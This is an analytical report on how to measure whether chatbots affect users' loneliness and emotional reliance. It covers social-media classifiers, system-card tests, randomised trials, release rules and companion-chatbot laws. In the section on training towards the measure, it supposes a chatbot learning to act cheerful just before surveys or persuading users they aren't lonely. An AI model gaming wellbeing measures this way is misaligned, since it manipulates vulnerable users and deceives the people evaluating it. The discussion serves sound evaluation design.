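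Liu, Ungar and colleagues (2022), in *Head versus heart*, compared the Facebook posts of 2,986 consenting adults with their own answers to the three-item UCLA loneliness scale. Lonelier people used "I" more and "we" less, but the links were weak. The strongest correlation for any category of words was .12, which accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in loneliness. Classifiers that combine many words should do better. Of the 31 categories related to loneliness, 27 were also related to depression, and the link with "I" disappeared once the researchers adjusted for depression. A classifier trained to detect loneliness may therefore detect general unhappiness.

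The classifiers for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts have a similar weakness. They were trained on posts in forums on those subjects, such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, and not on diagnoses. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested models that relied on three common substitutes for a diagnosis. The models did well on data like their training data but poorly on actual patients.

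### Public posts and private conclusions

An ethics board reviewed the Aalto study. The researchers replaced usernames with codes, removed identifying details and paraphrased quotations. The interviewees gave consent and could skip questions or withdraw, but the Reddit users, including more than 36,000 people in the three comparison groups, had no such choice. The researchers could check up to two years of a user's posts for signs of suicidal thinking, even if that user had been commenting on a picture of a puppy.

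A classifier that combines a person's public posts creates new, much more sensitive information, which may be wrong. For example, it might infer a suicide risk from a bad night mentioned in one forum and a lost job mentioned in another, though the person never said they might be suicidal. The usual defence, that the posts were already public, does not cover this inference. Unlike classifiers that companies run on private chats, anyone with a copy of the posts can use these, including an employer or an insurer. The researchers warn against applying their results to individuals, and note that the classifiers may work less well on the language of marginalised groups.

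Sharing data adds to the risk. Jiang and colleagues put their labelled posts online for other researchers, along with the writer's age, gender, occupation and mental health where the post mentioned them. They left out posts the writers had already deleted, but a writer who deletes a post later can't remove it from copies others have downloaded. Anyone who searches for a distinctive sentence from a post may also find the writer's account.

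Asking tens of thousands of anonymous account holders for permission would be impractical, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused. Researchers could still consult the forums' moderators, announce the study, let people opt out, and delete individual scores after calculating the averages. They could also invite a few hundred forum members to give informed consent, complete a loneliness scale and share their posts, as Liu and colleagues did on Facebook. Comparing these volunteers' answers with the classifier's scores would show how well it measures loneliness.

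## Using these measures in safety evaluations

AI companies test how a new model responds to lonely or distressed users before releasing it, and publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. These tests mostly score what the model writes. They don't measure whether its users become lonelier or see less of their friends, although a few randomised trials have shown that such effects can be measured.

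### What developers test now

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test of emotional reliance that the company introduced in October 2025. A language model checks whether replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that compliance rose from 50% to 97% between two versions of GPT-5.

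*OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* also reports other estimates OpenAI made that month. In a given week, 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the users flagged for attachment sent as many messages on average as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages were flagged for it. If they sent five times as many, about 4% were.

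OpenAI does not seem to have updated these shares. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion, so 0.15% would be more than 1.5 million people if that share has not changed. Because these signs are so rare, false positives could make up much of the total.

OpenAI's newer tests simulate whole conversations with difficult users and count the share of replies that comply with its policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the new ChatGPT model for Plus and Pro subscribers, with the model it replaced:

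| Simulated conversations about | Previous model (GPT-5.5 Instant, June) | New model (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the fall for self-harm was statistically significant, but small differences per reply can matter over a long conversation. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply about emotional reliance in 20 replies would rise from 20% to 55%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary users would encounter far fewer bad replies.

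OpenAI released the model after an experiment with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects. Checking a worrying laboratory result against real use is sensible, but the card gives no sample size, so readers cannot tell how large an increase the experiment could have missed. The experiment also scored the model's replies and did not measure the users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next major model improved on all three subjects, and on a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (late October 2026) lists the same kinds of test alongside MentalHealthBench, which more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop. MentalHealthBench covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, but it too evaluates the chatbot's responses.

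Anthropic has published similar tests of how Claude replies to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. The research organisation Transluce independently tested 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It reported in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide.

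The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's tests check whether a reply broke the rules rather than whether it helped or harmed the user. A reply can follow the rules without helping. Many tests count a reply as good if it refers a suicidal user to a crisis line. But Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had recommended, and some found the referral distressing. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help.

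### Trials that measured people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run randomised trials that measured effects on users. In one trial of about 2,300 UK adults (Luettgau et al., 2025), participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group had a casual conversation. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem later reported following the advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

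In another project, with about 3,500 participants, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Relationship-seeking had some effects on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on social or emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

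Varying one feature at a time shows a developer which design choice to change. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied personalisation in a trial where 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

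Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, this one had no comparison group without a chatbot. But it included a measure that is harder to fake than a rating. After the last session, participants had to come up with unusual uses for a household item, and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The researchers counted how many of the AI's impossible suggestions participants accepted.

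Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Decisions about loneliness require studies that can detect smaller differences. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI for two weeks lowered loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations.

### A job for each measure

Scripted and simulated tests should come first, because they are inexpensive and put nobody at risk. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight and reject a model that tells a simulated lonely user to drop their friends. Because simulated users cannot become lonelier, a good score only justifies going on to test the model with people.

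These tests should cover weeks of use as well as single chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* analysed conversations between GPT-4.1 and 110 people over four weeks, and found that the model gradually asked fewer follow-up questions when users were distressed, a change that a one-day test would have missed. People also need to check automated labels, because the study's classifier recognised only 29% to 34% of the replies that human readers labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral. A company using that classifier could greatly underestimate how often its chatbot responds in these ways.

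Developers can also replay real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed details that identified users, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. This method uses realistic messages, but nobody knows how the user would have answered the new reply.

Evaluators also need to test the finished product. OpenAI runs many of its model tests without ChatGPT's added safeguards. These tests show how the model itself behaves, but they don't test whether the safeguards work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested the app in 2026. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts.

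The second step is a small randomised trial. Suppose a company recruits 600 current users, including many heavy users, and everyone keeps the old model for two weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, then switch to the new model for another two weeks. All participants answer the ULS-8 at the end of each two-week period. They also answer five short prompts a day about how lonely they feel and who they are with. The prompts arrive at random times because any harm may come after the chat.

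Both groups use a chatbot and answer the same questions, and the company does not have to tell them which model is new. Demand effects should therefore be much weaker than in a trial that compares a companion chatbot with word games, although people may notice a change in the chatbot's personality.

A trial of this size can detect only fairly large effects. If the change in the share of prompts that people answer in company has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, a trial with 300 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points, or half an hour of a 16-hour day. A trial can also reveal problems that nobody thought to include in scripted tests. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the chatbot escalating the emotional content of some conversations and changed its instructions before the main trial.

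The third stage is a gradual release, in which one randomly chosen group of users receives the new model and another keeps the old one. Logs suit this stage because they cover huge numbers of users at little extra cost. The company could compare the two groups on time spent, late-night use and the share of users whose messages suggest attachment.

Detecting changes in rare signs requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% of users, the company would need about 287,000 people per group, which is less than 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The company should run the classifier only on users' messages, because a new model that uses fewer pet names could lower the score without making anyone less attached.

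More minutes of use are not harmful in themselves, since people may use a better model more because it fixes their spreadsheets faster. The company should therefore also send a short loneliness questionnaire to a random sample of each group.

Finally, evaluators could look for effects that take months to appear by recruiting a few thousand volunteers to a panel that links their chat logs to monthly questionnaires and, for those who agree, phone sensing. A university or public body should hold the data. Evaluators could use the sensor data to check whether people who report more loneliness are also spending more time at home, and ask them in the questionnaires whether they mind this.

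With a panel alone, researchers would have the same trouble establishing cause and effect as with the year-long surveys. But the company could randomly choose which members receive each new model early, and once a year researchers could ask a random group to take a break from AI. The panel would still under-represent people who refuse to share their data, and they may include the heaviest users.

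### A worked release rule

For safety, it is better for companies to test whether they can rule out that a new model is worse than the old one by more than an acceptable amount. Medical researchers call a trial that tests this a non-inferiority trial, and they call the acceptable amount the margin. Companies usually test instead whether the new model is significantly worse.

The margin is partly a moral choice. Since giving up AI for two weeks lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, a margin of 0.10 would allow a single update to do as much harm as that break undid. Suppose a regulator chooses half of that, 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.04 points on the ULS-8. The rule could be:

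The new model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in loneliness (new minus old) lies below 0.05.

The calculation uses the same ingredients as the smallest detectable difference in the MIT and OpenAI trial:

people per group = 2 × 2.80² × (1 − r²) / margin²

With r at 0.84, as in that trial, and a margin of 0.05, this gives about 1,850 people per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, the company must recruit about 4,600 in total. A new model exactly as good as the old one would then have an 80% chance of passing, and one worse by the full margin would have a 2.5% chance.

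Here are four possible results, with differences in standard deviations:

| People per group | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval | Significantly worse? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.00 | −0.087 to +0.087 | No | No |
| 1,850 | +0.01 | −0.025 to +0.045 | No | Yes |
| 1,850 | +0.03 | −0.005 to +0.065 | No | No |
| 11,500 | +0.03 | +0.016 to +0.044 | Yes | Yes |

A press release might describe the first and third results as "no significant effect on loneliness", but neither justifies a full release under this rule, because the harm could be larger than the margin. In the last, the company knows that the model makes people slightly lonelier and releases it because the regulator has decided that this increase is tolerable. Some people will find that uncomfortable, but the decision is at least made openly.

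The 600-person trial cannot meet the 0.05 rule, because it can usually rule out only differences above 0.12. The trial is meant to stop a bad model before thousands of people use it. The company would apply the 0.05 rule during the gradual release, before making the model available to everyone.

A pass shows that the new model is not much worse than the old one for the average participant during the trial, but both could still be harmful. Small losses can also add up over several updates. A model that was really worse by 0.01 would pass about 61% of the time, and ten such updates in a row would produce a total loss of 0.10. OpenAI's August card compares ChatGPT models from May, June and August, so ten updates might not take long. Companies should compare each new model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

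Careless trials are also more likely to pass a model as safe, because they tend to shrink the measured effect. If half the people with the new model hardly use it, a true effect of 0.08 among the others will look like 0.04. A questionnaire whose scores change too slowly also makes the effect look smaller. In an ordinary trial, these faults would make it harder for a company to show a benefit.

One remedy is to add a third group who give up AI for the same two weeks. If their loneliness falls by about 0.10, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the trial was able to detect a change of that size. If it doesn't, the comparison between the other two groups deserves less trust. Researchers could also use this group to compare the new model with no AI use, though participants would know they had given up AI.

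### Harm to a few people

Because use is skewed, a tiny change in the average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a new model made 1% of users lonelier by one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, well inside the margin.

The company could instead count how many people get much worse, but this takes a large sample because scores change even when AI has no effect. If scores are as stable as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and changes follow a bell curve, about 4% of people will rise by at least one standard deviation over a month by chance. The company would need about 6,700 people per group to detect an increase from 4% to 5%. This is possible during a gradual release of a popular product, but not in a small trial.

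A trial is more efficient if it focuses on groups where harm is likely. Before seeing the results, the company should name the groups it is worried about, such as people who were already very lonely or the heaviest 2% of users, and recruit extra people from them. Each group should have its own margin. The company must identify heavy users from their behaviour before the trial, because the new model may change who becomes a heavy user.

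Even this will miss very rare, severe harms. If a chatbot contributes to one suicide among several million users, no feasible trial will detect it. Companies need a way for families and doctors to report such cases, and someone independent to investigate them.

### When companies train towards the measure

Once a score affects whether a model can be released, developers have a reason to improve their score in the easiest way, even if that doesn't make anyone less lonely. A company judged on crisis referrals can give a crisis line's phone number whenever a user sounds sad. If regulators count minutes of use, it can make replies shorter.

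Zuromski and colleagues point out that chatbot companies largely regulate themselves and can devise the metrics for judging their own products. They also report that the latest models all achieve near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks. Some of that is real progress, but it means that these benchmarks can no longer help people choose between the models.

Measuring people makes a safety evaluation harder to cheat, but not impossible. If a company trains its chatbot to lower users' scores on a weekly loneliness questionnaire, the chatbot could learn to be especially cheerful just before users fill it in, or to persuade them that they aren't lonely. Companies should therefore keep the wellbeing answers out of training, and an outside organisation should send the survey prompts at times the company doesn't know.

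OpenAI already keeps part of its testing for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) separate from training. For GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking program that had not generated any training data. Companies could likewise test models with simulated lonely users from a program that had not generated training data. An outside evaluator could also choose from a large set of measures after training had finished, so that developers would have to improve all of them.

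### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, is the best-known law on companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts customer-service bots and some others. As signed, it requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break.

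From July 2027, it also requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The reports may not include personal information about users.

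None of this requires a company to measure loneliness, dependence or time with other people. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. If it doubles, users may be in more distress, the company may have more users, or its classifier may have become more sensitive. A company that misses most suicidal messages will report few referrals, which could make its product look safer than it is. The report would be more useful if it included the number of users, the classifier's error rates and some evidence of what people did after a referral.

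New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis procedures and regular reminders, but it does not require a comparable yearly report. Either state could take the modest next step of requiring the largest companies to publish the design and results of any trial they use to claim that a product is safe or good for wellbeing. Companies would not have to collect new data, and outsiders could see the margin, the sample and the number of people who dropped out.

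### The case against heavy monitoring

Linking a participant's chats, movements and loneliness scores would create a very sensitive record. An employer or a hostile former partner could learn far more from it than from any of the three alone. People who know they are being monitored might also talk to the AI differently. Someone who thinks that mentioning despair will set off an alert may stop mentioning it, and lose a source of comfort without gaining another.

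OpenAI has good reason to fix ChatGPT's parental alerts, which failed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test. But simply lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms, and more parents would receive a frightening message about a child who was writing a song or asking about a novel. The measures used to compare models don't need to produce alerts about individuals, and companies should keep the two systems separate. A comparison of two large groups is useful even when the classifier is often wrong about particular people, provided that it makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups.

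Small developers would struggle to pay for these evaluations. If each participant in the 4,600-person trial spends an hour and a half on prompts and questionnaires, paying them $20 an hour, the rate Akbulut and colleagues paid, would cost about $140,000 per release, not counting staff. A companion app with 20,000 users would also have too few people for the comparison of logs, which needs 287,000 per group. Strict rules might leave the market to the few companies that can meet them.

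Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because small companion apps may attract some of the loneliest users. A public body could instead run shared trials of several apps, with one comparison group for all of them, and charge each company according to its revenue. Many small apps also run on models from a few large developers, who could test those models and publish the results. App makers would then need to test only what they had added, such as a romantic character or pleas for users not to leave.

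For most updates, scripted tests and a randomised gradual release with a short anonymous survey would probably be enough. Neither requires researchers to read conversations or track anyone's location. The small trial makes most sense when a company changes something likely to affect relationships, such as memory, voice or personality. Researchers should use phone sensing only with the volunteer panel.
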